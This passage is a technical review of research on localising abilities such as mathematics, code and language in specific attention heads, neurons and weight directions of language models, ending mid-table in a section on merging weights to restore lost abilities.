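| C and D | 80 |
| B and E | 40 |
| A and F | 80 |

Several explanations fit these scores exactly. One is that removing B lowers the score by 30 points, removing E lowers it by 10, and the other heads don't matter. Another is that removing A lowers it by 30, removing E lowers it by 40, and removing F raises it by 30. Ignoring signs, the effects add up to 40 points in the first explanation and 100 in the second. The method selects the first because it is based on the assumption that only a few heads matter for a task.

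Lasso, the regression technique that Bair and colleagues use, makes this preference precise. It chooses the effects x that minimise

(1/2M) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ · Σⱼ |xⱼ|

Here M is the number of tests, yᵢ is the score in test i, β₀ is the score with all heads on, and Φᵢⱼ is 1 if head j was off in test i and 0 otherwise. The first term penalises a poor fit, the second penalises large effects, and λ sets the balance between them. The researchers then take the five heads with the most negative effects.

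Switching off components can also improve performance, evidently because some heads can interfere with a task. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), switching off a few heads raised the arithmetic score of the model SmolLM3 from 70.4% to 83.5%.

The method also assumes that the effects of removing individual heads add up, which fails when one head can compensate for the loss of another. If removing either head alone leaves the score unchanged but removing both lowers it by 30 points, only tests that switch off both can reveal their effect. For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues ran 100 tests with 2% of the heads off in each. A given pair would be off together in about one test in 2,500, so the search would almost certainly miss such a pair.

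### What five heads remove

The table shows the effect of removing the five heads found for mathematics and the five found for code. The code test is MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. "General loss" is the average loss on four tests of common sense, reading and knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K before | Points lost | General loss | MBPP before | Points lost | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
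| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 40.6 | 1.0 | 58.4 | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 40.8 | 1.3 | 46.2 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | 22.8 | 1.0 | 32.2 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 | 23.3 | 0.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 | 60.5 | 1.0 | 37.6 | 34.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 | 31.7 | 0.7 | 53.6 | 49.0 | 1.8 |

Removing the mathematics heads lowered every model's GSM8K score by about half or more. The results for code varied more. The Llama models lost only about a fifth of their MBPP scores, while the Qwen models lost nearly all of theirs. Qwen-2.5-14B scored zero in all three runs, possibly because it no longer produced usable programs, even if it retained some knowledge of programming.

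In Llama-3.1-8B, two heads account for most of the drop in maths performance. Removing only head 13 of layer 15 and head 21 of layer 16 (counting from zero) lowers the maths score by 35 points. In one run, removing the top head alone lowered it by 28.1 points and left the general average unchanged. Nikankin and colleagues had already identified both heads. When the model processes a sum, one head tends to attend to the first number and the other to the second. The heads may therefore be retrieving the numbers for a calculation, which is a much narrower function than mathematical ability.

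Other results for this model fit that reading. Deleting the heads found with GSM8K also lowered the score on a test of bare arithmetic by 60 points, from 85.3%. The model doesn't have to write out its working on that test, so the loss can't come from trouble with long answers.

In the smallest Llama model, by contrast, removing the GSM8K heads cut the GSM8K score from 32.9% to 10.1% but lowered the arithmetic score only from 51.7% to 49.7%. When Bair and colleagues searched with the arithmetic test, they found five entirely different heads. This model's "mathematics heads" therefore seem to do something needed for word problems but not for sums, such as reading the problem or keeping track of the steps.

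### How reliable the lists are

Different searches only partly agree on the heads. Bair and colleagues ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B by switching them off one at a time, then checked how many of the top ones the group method recovered. With 100 tests, it found on average half of the top two and a third of the top five. With 300 tests, it found two thirds of the top two and just over half of the top five. They say this is because only two heads matter much, and the other three in the top five have small effects that are hard to rank. Another likely reason is that each head was off in only about two of the 100 tests. The exact list of five is therefore unreliable, although removing the heads on it consistently does damage.

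Choosing a fair random control is also harder for heads than for weights. The 6-point loss from removing five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B is an average, with a standard deviation almost as large. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one selected head cut a model's GSM8K score from 68.8% to 1.4%. Of three random heads from early layers, two had almost no effect when removed, but removing the third lowered the score by 45 points. The researchers drew no conclusion from the selected head and recommended comparing it with 10 to 20 random heads from each group of layers. They also wanted to check whether the model was still writing answers in a usable format.

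### Heads that serve everything

Bair and colleagues excluded the universal heads, which many tasks depend on, before reporting these results. Most universal heads are in the first two layers. With one of them removed, Llama-3.1-8B often repeated a single sentence of its working on GSM8K and answered every MBPP task with the same function for testing prime numbers. It had apparently lost something basic that it needs to write coherent answers.

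In the Llama models, removing most of these universal heads clearly lowers scores on the general tests. But removing the universal head in Qwen-2.5-14B lowered its scores by 19.7 points on mathematics and 44.5 on code, and by only 1.9 on the general tests. Removing the same model's code heads, which the researchers describe as specific, lowered the general score slightly more, by 2.2 points. A small drop on the general tests therefore doesn't rule out that a "mathematics head" is equally important for code. The detailed results don't settle this either, because they include no code, swearing or rhyming scores for models without their mathematics heads.

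Qwen-2.5-7B, which had the largest drop on GSM8K, may have lost more than maths. Four of its five listed maths heads are in the first two layers, where universal heads are usually found, and one of them is also on the list for rhyming. These lists are noisy, so the overlap may be chance. Testing the model on code after removing the heads would be an easy way to check whether the damage is limited to maths.

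### Heads that serve a test format

The search produced a misleading result when Bair and colleagues applied it to WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing one head from the first layer lowered the biology score from 64.5% to 23.4%, about what guessing would give. The GSM8K score fell by only 1.3 points, and the code scores fell by less than one.

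The chemistry and cybersecurity scores also fell to about the guessing level, as did the score on MMLU, which covers dozens of subjects. Someone who tested only biology, mathematics and code would have missed this and might have concluded that the dangerous knowledge was gone. Bair and colleagues conclude that the model probably uses the head for knowledge questions in a multiple-choice format. It can't need the head for every multiple-choice test, because the score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, didn't fall. Perhaps the head helps the model match an answer to its letter. In any case, the model may well still be able to explain the biology in its own words.

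Llama-3.2-1B has a similar head, but the researchers found none in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the five heads found for each WMDP subject, including biology, lowered that model's scores by only 0.5 to 3.2 points, although the same method had removed half of its school mathematics ability.

### Arithmetic in symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* whether a model uses the same neurons for a calculation however it is phrased. They gave three Llama models the same additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. Every answer was a single token between 0 and 999, so the models did not write out any working.

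They first trained a simple classifier to read the answer from the residual stream. In Llama-3-8B, it succeeded more than half the time from layer 19 of 32 onwards, in all three formats. They therefore searched for neurons from layer 16 on, at the last token before the answer. To rank the neurons, they replaced each one's value with its value from a problem with different numbers, and measured how much probability this moved away from the right answer. The neurons that ranked highly in all three formats formed the shared set. The overlap between formats was greatest among the 50 to 100 or so highest-ranked neurons in each layer, out of 14,336.

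Two interventions tested this set. In the knockout test, the researchers set the shared neurons to their average values and left everything else alone. In the keep-only test, they kept the shared neurons and set all the other feed-forward neurons from layer 16 on to their averages. They scored both tests with a measure called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (c − b) / (g − b)

Faithfulness depends on the right answer's score as a fraction of the highest score that any token receives. This fraction is g in the intact model, c after the intervention, and b when every head and feed-forward neuron is set to its average. Faithfulness is (c − b)/(g − b), so if g is 1, b is 0.4 and c is 0.94, it is 0.54/0.60, or 0.9. The model still gets the answer wrong in this example, because another token has a higher score, so a faithfulness of 0.9 doesn't mean that the model gets 90% of answers right.

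With roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer, faithfulness for addition and subtraction came close to that of the intact model. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Knocking out the shared neurons made faithfulness fall quickly, while knocking out the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues call the neurons necessary and sufficient for arithmetic only within the late feed-forward layers. The keep-only test leaves all attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, whereas the baseline b replaces them. Faithfulness could therefore be well above zero even if no neurons were kept, so the comparison with random neurons is more informative than the score itself. The shared neurons did consistently better than the random ones.

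The result fits well with the two heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B. Heads in layers 15 and 16 move the numbers to where the model uses them, and neurons from about that depth onward then compute the answer. The two studies may have found different stages of the same calculation, in which case the model would need both.

### Repairing a failed calculation

Models sometimes solve a calculation in one format but fail it in another. Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' values from a successful attempt into a failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the values of random neurons corrected almost none.

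They conclude that failures come from the state of a shared mechanism, not from separate mechanisms for each format. The experiment only partly supports this. The successful attempt used the same numbers, so its neurons may already have carried the finished answer, and copying them would supply that answer wherever the failed attempt had gone wrong. Copying only the earliest of these layers, before the classifier can read the answer, would better test whether the shared neurons calculate it.

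The neurons' roles also varied between formats. Many neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as results in a certain range or with a certain remainder. For addition, 54% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of pattern types in all three formats. For the other operations, only 20% to 25% did, though partial matches were much more common.

The study didn't test whether removing these neurons damages anything besides arithmetic. The Python prompts contained only sums, so they provide little evidence about programming. The neurons are important for arithmetic in several formats, but nobody has shown that they are specific to it.

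### What counts as sparing everything else

The number of other skills that these studies measured is small:

| Study | Part removed | Tests of other skills |
|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | Mathematics weights | Reading, general knowledge, dialogue, common sense, text prediction |
| Bair and colleagues | Mathematics heads | Four question-answering tests |
| Naganna and colleagues | Arithmetic neurons | None |

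None of them removed mathematics and then reported a code score, although code is one of the abilities most likely to share parts with it. Armstrong and colleagues did the reverse experiment, and the damage was large. They removed the 2% of neurons most selective for code and tested three models on 150 GSM8K questions:

| Model | Intact | Without random neurons | Without code neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
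| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.3% | 29.3% | 5.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.7% | 34.0% | 18.0% |

These neurons had looked almost perfectly specific in the tests of text prediction. Yet deleting them lowered the models' mathematics scores by 16 to 24 points more than deleting random neurons did. With 150 questions, a difference of a few points could be chance, but this difference is too large and consistent for that.

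An average can also hide a large drop on one test. Removing the code heads from Qwen-2.5-7B lowered the general average by 3.7 points, mostly because the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a text, fell by 9.1 points. The MMLU score fell by only 0.6. Bair and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that removing the mathematics heads leaves the ability to generate fluent text intact. That may be true, but in all four general tests the model chooses between given answers, so the tests don't measure this ability.

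To show that a deletion removes only mathematics, researchers would need to test the model on related skills, such as code, logic and physics, and on tasks that require equally long written answers. The model would have to do well on these tests before the deletion, and the researchers would have to report the worst loss as well as the average. How much damage is acceptable depends on the purpose. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* groups arithmetic, logic and code into a single domain called formal reasoning, so neurons shared among them would count as evidence of modularity. The same neurons would be a problem for a developer who wants to delete one of the three skills and keep the others.

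## How separate are abilities inside a model?

In people, damage confined to the brain's language areas can severely impair language while leaving arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. Several groups have looked for a similar separation in language models, and their results seem to conflict.

### A language network

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied neuroscientists' procedure for finding the brain's language areas to 18 models. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve made-up words, then selected the units whose activations were most reliably higher on the sentences. A unit here is one coordinate of the residual stream at the end of a layer, so Llama-3.1-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units.

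The top 1% of units were then removed from ten of the models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were removed instead. Removing only the top 0.125% of units noticeably lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while removing random units had little effect. Models became much worse at judging whether a sentence is grammatical or positive in tone, but their ability to decide whether a passage answers a question declined less.

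The same approach worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. Removing these units hurt performance on difficult mathematics problems more than removing random units did, but only in three of ten models. The researchers looked for social reasoning units by comparing stories about people's false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, and found specialised units in four models.

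The language units responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, but this doesn't make them specific to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without them can't understand its input and so can't perform any task posed in words. A person with damaged language areas can still do a sum written in digits, but a language model receives everything as text.

### Four domains in larger models

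*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* found much sharper boundaries between abilities in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Of its 46 tasks, eight test language (mostly grammar), 20 test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine test reasoning about physical objects, and nine test reasoning about people. These domains depend on different networks in the human brain.

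Every problem has two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers ran both through the model and scored each feed-forward neuron just before the answer:

score = (z − z′) · g

Here z and z′ are the neuron's values on the original and the alternative version, and g is the gradient, which measures how much a small rise in the neuron's value favours the original answer over the alternative one. This method, called attribution patching, estimates what would happen if the neuron took its value from the other version. Here are three hypothetical neurons:

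| Neuron | Value on 86 + 15 | Value on 86 + 16 | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Neurons A and B both respond to the difference between the sums, but A influences the answer and B hardly does. Searches that measure only activity miss this distinction, so the method improves on them. Neuron C has the most influence but scores zero because its value is the same in both versions.

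The researchers selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which is 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured overlap as the number of neurons two tasks share, divided by the number selected for either task. This overlap averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. Two sets of equal size with those overlaps would share about 23% and 6% of their neurons, while two random sets would share well under 1%. Tasks in the same domain therefore share many top neurons, but most of each task's top neurons still differ from those of other tasks in its domain.

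A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps recovered the four domains well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Tasks in the same domain also use similar words, but clustering by the text of the prompts scored at most 0.39. In GPT-2 small, which could do the language tasks but failed at reasoning, the neurons divided only into language and everything else. The domains' neurons lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, though language also has many in early ones.

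### Misleading a model and removing a part

The researchers tested the selected neurons on a different task by replacing their values with those from the alternative version of that task's problem. In Qwen2.5-32B only, they also ran the test with the neurons set to zero. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, and the swap results are averages over six models.

| Neurons selected for | Swap: same domain | Swap: other domains | Zero: same domain | Zero: other domains |
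|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The same-domain columns leave out the task the researchers used to select the neurons, so they show only effects that carried over to a related task. The neurons are clearly selective for their own domain, except in the swap result for social reasoning, which could be chance (p = 0.074).

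Swapping does more damage than zeroing because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. For 86 + 15, the swapped neurons act as if the sum were 86 + 16 and push the answer towards 102. Zeroing only removes the neurons' evidence, and the model loses just 1.5 to 8.5 points on related tasks. These neurons therefore influence the answer strongly, but the model can usually do without them. Deleting formal reasoning would require removing much more than these neurons.

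### Does losing language mean losing everything?

The two studies' findings on language seem to conflict. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that removing language units disables every verbal task, but in the 46-task study, removing language neurons lowers scores in other domains by less than a point.

The number of units removed doesn't explain this. One percent of the units in Llama-3.1-8B is about 1,311, the same as the number of neurons selected per task in the smallest of the six larger models. The 46-task study also included a much bigger deletion, zeroing the top 5% of language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B. When asked how heat changes a rubber band, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. This is only one example, but a model that had lost its language completely could not have produced that answer.

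The kind of unit removed probably matters more. Each coordinate of the residual stream contains the sum of everything earlier layers have added to it. Removing one can therefore erase contributions from many neurons and attention heads, whereas removing a feed-forward neuron erases only that neuron's contribution.

The two studies also define language differently. Comparing sentences to made-up words selects anything the model uses to process meaningful text. Comparing "this hat" to "these hats" selects neurons that track singular and plural. A model can lose the ability to track plurals and still understand a question about rubber bands. Both results may therefore be right, one about reading in general and the other about grammar. Researchers could check this by using each comparison to select feed-forward neurons in the same model, removing the same number for each, and testing arithmetic.

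### Channels that everything needs

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, searched for parts that different abilities share instead of specialised ones. They call these parts keystone neurons, but their "neuron" is any row or column of a weight matrix, so most are channels in the sense used here. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and a Chinese word problem, and let it write its answers. In every matrix, they selected the channels that were among the most active on all four prompts. They then set more and more of the top-ranked ones to zero until the model's abilities collapsed.

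In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this took 90 channels, or 0.0072% of the total. The table gives scores in percent on MMLU, MATH500 (competition mathematics), MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) and EvalPlus (coding):

| Channels removed | MMLU | MATH500 | MGSM | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| 90 keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 random | 70.6 | 48.6 | 77.0 | 54.5 |
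| 90 with large weights | 67.6 | 29.5 | 64.5 | 44.3 |
| 14,272 random | 49.7 | 13.0 | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| 144,064 random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It took about 1,600 times as many randomly chosen channels to match the effect of the keystone channels. The keystone set also hardly depends on the prompts used to find it, since five groups of prompts gave sets that overlapped by 97% on average in this model and by at least 74% in the others.

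The collapse follows partly from the definition, since the search stops where the model fails, but the controls show that so few channels would not normally cause it. Guessing would give about 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores zero must have stopped producing usable answers. Qwen3-8B scored zero on all four tests too, although its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5. A model that still predicts text this well has kept some of what it knew, and may have lost something narrower that it needs to write an answer, much as the models without a universal head did.

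Keystone channels resemble massive activations, but when Ji and colleagues fixed these channels at their average values, every score was still zero. But they calculated the averages from the tokens of the model's answers, and massive activations mostly occur on the first token of the whole text. If the replacement also covered that token, it would have erased any massive activation there. A useful further control would be to remove channels that are as active as the keystone ones, but only on some of the prompts.

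Keystone channels are compatible with the four domains. These channels have high and comparatively steady activity, so many of them probably behave like neuron C in the example above, with nearly the same value on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Attribution patching would give them a score near zero, however much the model depends on them. The 46-task study therefore measures how separate the *differences* between problems are, and leaves out most of what all problems share.

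In one random control, removing 126 channels from Qwen3-8B lowered its MATH500 score from 94.2% to 63.8% but changed its scores on the other three tests by less than two points. If a search had selected these channels, they would have looked specific to difficult mathematics. A more likely explanation is that long chains of reasoning are fragile, so slight damage anywhere in the model can make them fail.

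### Abilities as directions

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, argue that searching for components is the wrong approach, because one component can serve several abilities and one ability can involve many components. They describe an ability as a few directions in each of many weight matrices. To remove it, they leave a matrix W unchanged and train a small addition to its output:

h = Wx + (α/r) · B(Ax)

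A turns the input x into r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. The number r is the rank of the edit. Fu and colleagues use a rank of 2 and set α to 16, so the multiplier α/r is 8.

Suppose the rank and the multiplier are both 1, A is (1, 0, −1) and B is (1, 2, 0). For the input (1, 2, 1), A gives 1 − 1 = 0, so nothing changes. For the input (3, 2, 1), A gives 3 − 1 = 2, and the output changes by (2, 4, 0). The edit changes the first two output channels in a fixed ratio of 1 to 2, and only when the first and third input entries differ. Rewriting a single channel's row is a special case in which B has only one nonzero entry.

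Fu and colleagues train the edit on questions with one right and one wrong answer, such as translating "cat" into French as "chat" or "chien". The main part of the loss is

log p(right) − log p(wrong)

If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.1, the natural log of their ratio is about 2.08, and it falls to 0 when the two probabilities are equal. Another term penalises the edit for changing the model's activations on ordinary text. Two more terms keep the edit's weights small and push many of them towards zero.

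The paper compares SCALPEL with eight other methods that locate important components. Each method could change only the ten components it ranked highest. For each ability, the table compares SCALPEL with the other method that removed the most of that ability in Llama-3.2-1B. The general score is the percent accuracy on 24 kinds of task. The intact model has a perplexity of 11.1 and a general score of 50.

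| Ability | Points lost: SCALPEL | Points lost: rival | Perplexity: SCALPEL | Perplexity: rival | General score: SCALPEL | General score: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 20 | 18 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 49 | 45 |
| Common sense | 21 | 18 | 11.2 | 27.1 | 47 | 18 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 43 | 38 | 11.2 | 104 | 49 | 4 |
| Moral reasoning | 28 | 25 | 11.1 | 16.6 | 50 | 38 |
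| Analogies | 20 | 11 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 48 | 38 |

SCALPEL's main advantage is that it does less damage to other abilities. The tests had only 20 to 40 questions, so the difference between losing 20 and 18 points on translation may be a single question. Comparing SCALPEL with the most destructive competing method also exaggerates the contrast. On moral reasoning, for example, one competing method removed 22 points and kept a general score of 47.

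The comparison doesn't show that directions are better units than components, because the edits were also made differently. SCALPEL trains its edit to remove one ability while preserving performance on ordinary text. The other methods only locate components, and the researchers then added random noise to those components. To isolate the effect of the unit, they would have to train channels with the same loss and the same number of adjustable values. In a matrix with 3,584 inputs and outputs, a rank-2 edit has 2 × (3,584 + 3,584) = 14,336 adjustable values, as many as four rows.

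It is also doubtful that the edit always removes the ability. The main term keeps falling after the two answers become equally likely, so it rewards the model for preferring the wrong one. In one example, the right name's probability was 0.31 higher than the wrong name's before the edit and 0.22 lower afterwards. In a wider test of 24 abilities, accuracy on calculations fell from 100% to 0%. Fu and colleagues count an answer as correct if it has a higher probability than the wrong one, so a model that could no longer calculate should score about 50%. A score of zero suggests that the model still distinguishes the answers but now prefers the wrong ones. Results for the other abilities varied. Moral reasoning fell from 94.4% to 19.4%, but analogies fell only from 79.5% to 75.0%, and spatial reasoning improved slightly.

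Fu and colleagues also tried ranks of 1, 4 and 8. Higher ranks generally removed less of an ability, which they take as support for the idea that abilities occupy few directions. But a rank-8 edit can do everything a rank-2 edit can, so if it does worse, the training failed to find an available solution. That failure is little evidence about the ability itself. Even when a small edit disables an ability, the ability may occupy many more directions than the edit changes, because disrupting one necessary part can be enough to disable the whole.

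### Heads that get in the way

*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* shows that removing parts of a model often improves an ability, which could not happen if each part served one ability and left the others alone. The researchers switched off each attention head in turn, selected the ten whose removal gave the best results, and tried all combinations of up to three of these. They then tested the best combination on new questions. Scores improved in all twelve pairings of three models with four tests, by 1.3 to 13.1 points. Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance, since 1.6 points on the coding test is only eight problems, but chance is unlikely to explain why SmolLM3 got 131 more sums right out of 1,000.

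They suggest that such heads could come from a compromise between tasks. In their simplified model, two tasks share an input U. The right answer to task A doesn't depend on U, while the answer to task B includes 2 × U. The model has no information about which task it is doing, so it learns to include 1 × U in its output for both, and each task has an average squared error of 1. Removing the head that carries U reduces task A's error to 0 and raises task B's to 4. The researchers proved that training from small random weights concentrates each input in one of the three heads. In four ninths of cases, the head that carries U carries nothing else that the tasks need, so removing it has no other effect on either task.

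This means the same process can produce both localisation and interference, since a head specialised for task B can still harm task A. The theory doesn't show that SmolLM3's heads work this way. The main results don't include scores on other tasks after the arithmetic heads were removed, so they don't show whether the model got worse at those tasks as it got better at arithmetic. The removed heads may have been of little use for any task.

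### Small groups with narrow jobs

The studies so far began with abilities that people had named. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead derived groups of neurons from the model. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer, measuring influence as a neuron's value times its gradient. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, then divided the resulting network into communities of up to 128 neurons.

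One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed when they removed neurons. Removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99. When they instead removed all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers' feed-forward blocks, keeping the six and four "always on" neurons, the divergence was 0.053. So within those layers, the six neurons are necessary and, together with the always-on ones, sufficient.

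None of the community's six neurons is necessary by itself. On prompts where the community was active, removing any single neuron left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07. Removing the two most important neurons together raised it to 0.65, and removing a third as well raised it to 2.20. In another community, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing just one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

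Most communities of neurons do something much narrower than a benchmark measures. About 42% complete common phrases such as "each other", and nearly 20% make particular words less likely. Only 3.7% retrieve information or compute, including a group of eight neurons for addition and one of 42 for multiplication. The multiplication group also helps convert kilometres into miles. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer of this model that add numbers and also answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. The model may therefore divide naturally by computation rather than by subject, with mathematics using many small groups of neurons that other subjects also use.

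Communities of neurons explain only part of the model. A community passed the tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline, and for at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues note that their method may miss many groups, partly because it examines only the last token and places each neuron in just one community at a time, so the low coverage is not evidence that the rest of the model lacks such groups.

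### Is the channel the right unit?

There is fairly good evidence that feed-forward neurons specialise. The 46-task study and the work on neuron communities both found specialisation. Li and Subramani also found it in neurons, but hardly any in whole heads and blocks. These findings are encouraging for methods that select gate and up channels, but less informative about output and down channels, which are closer to AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units. Nobody has yet compared channels with directions under equal conditions, so SCALPEL's argument against components remains unsettled.

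How many units a study selects matters as much as what kind they are. In Qwen2.5-32B, the 46-task researchers repeated the swaps with larger sets of neurons:

| Neurons swapped | Points lost, same domain | Points lost, other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

The most influential neurons are the most specific, but there are too few of them to account for the whole ability. Removing a larger set damages the ability more, but also does more damage to other abilities. Masks based on activation differences also became less distinct when Jin and colleagues relaxed their threshold. In the same model, a study that selects 0.1% of units can therefore find clear separation between abilities, while one that selects 5% can find widespread sharing.

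Methods that find separation tend to set the shared parts aside first. Bair and colleagues filtered out universal heads, Shilov and colleagues kept the always-on neurons in place, and attribution patching cancels whatever two versions of a problem have in common. This is reasonable for finding what distinguishes one ability from another, but the results can't show that an ability would work without the shared parts.

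The disagreement over reasoning is harder to explain. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised reasoning units in only a minority of their models, while the 46-task study found specialised neurons in all six of its models. Model size could be the reason, since AlKhamissi and colleagues used models with at most 13 billion parameters and the 46-task study used models with at least 24 billion. The reason could also be method, since AlKhamissi and colleagues selected residual-stream coordinates by their activity, while the 46-task study selected neurons by their influence on the answer. Repeating the 46-task study on an 8-billion-parameter model that can solve most of the tasks would distinguish between these explanations. Most work on locating and transferring abilities uses models of about that size.

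## Can copying the located channels restore a lost ability?

Jin and colleagues designed ACT to repair specialised models. They test it mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which scores only about half as high as the general Qwen2.5 model on science questions in languages other than English and Chinese. ACT moves selected weights of the mathematics model towards the general model's. If the selected channels carry the lost ability, the model should improve at science without getting worse at mathematics.

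### Moving one row

ACT starts with nine masks, one for science in each language, which list the channels whose activations differ most between the two models. It joins them into a single mask. It then subtracts the mathematics model's weights from the general model's to get a task vector, and adds a scaled part of this vector to the rows in the mask:

θᵢ(merged) = θᵢ(target) + Σₘ λₘ · (θᵢ(source m) − θᵢ(target)) · 1(i ∈ Mₘ)

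Here θᵢ is the row of weights that produces channel i, and the target is the model being repaired. Each source model m has its own scaling factor λₘ and joined mask Mₘ. The last factor is 1 if channel i is in Mₘ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a selected row is (2, 0, 1) in the mathematics model and (4, 1, 1) in the general model, and the scaling factor is 0.4. The difference is (2, 1, 0), so ACT adds (0.8, 0.4, 0) and the new row is (2.8, 0.4, 1). For the input (1, 2, 1), the channel's output rises from 3 to 4.6, which is 40% of the way to the general model's output of 7. The main test also uses a factor of 0.4, so "copying" is a slightly loose term for moving each selected row less than halfway to the general model's row.

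ACT joins the masks before adding the vector because many channels are in several masks. If it added the vector once for each language, a row in all nine masks would move 3.6 times the full distance, and the first weight in the example would go from 2 to 9.2.

The moved rows now have to work with weights from a different model, so Jin and colleagues fine-tune the whole model for about two hours. They use 1,500 examples for each subject (mathematics and science) in each of 11 languages, or 33,000 in total.

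### Three other ways to merge

Jin and colleagues compare ACT with three methods that don't use activations. The simplest is task arithmetic, which adds the scaled task vector to all the weights.

*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) deals with conflicts between several source models. The method first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector. Across eleven tasks, keeping the top 20% preserved average performance. For each weight, the method then finds whether the positive or negative changes have the larger total size, and averages only the changes with that sign. If three models changed a weight by +6, −1 and −2, the positive changes total 6 and the negative ones 3, so the merged change is +6. An ordinary average would give +1.

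TIES has no conflicts to resolve when there is only one source model. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes such a case, in which one language model was merged into a vision-language model and the step for choosing a direction had no effect. The Qwen2.5 test also has one source, so TIES amounts to copying the weights that differ most. This makes it a useful comparison for ACT, which selects by activations.

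DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), drops a random share p of the weight changes made by fine-tuning and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). Suppose ten weights each changed by 0.002 and all their inputs are 1, so together they raise a channel's output by 0.02. If DARE drops nine of the changes and multiplies the tenth by ten, the output still rises by 0.02. With real weights and inputs, the rise is preserved only on average, but DARE still removed 90% of the changes from many fine-tuned models, and up to 99% from one with 70 billion parameters, with little loss of ability.

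DARE's success makes it harder to infer localisation from a sparse copy. If a random tenth of the weight changes, suitably scaled up, can reproduce almost the whole ability, then a successful copy of 10% of the weights doesn't show that those weights were special. To show that, the copy has to outperform a random copy of the same size.

Yu and colleagues found that DARE stops working when continued pretraining changes the weights by around 0.03, which can happen quickly. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes each weight by less than 0.002. Qwen2.5-Math went through continued pretraining, so the main test uses DARE in a case where its developers already expected it to fail.

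### What the copy restored

The table gives accuracy in percent. The mathematics score is the average for English and Chinese, and the science score is the average for Arabic, Bengali, Hungarian, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Vietnamese.

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 78.0 | 25.5 |
| Mathematics model | 88.2 | 12.3 |
| + task arithmetic | 87.6 | 13.4 |
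| + TIES | 88.4 | 13.0 |
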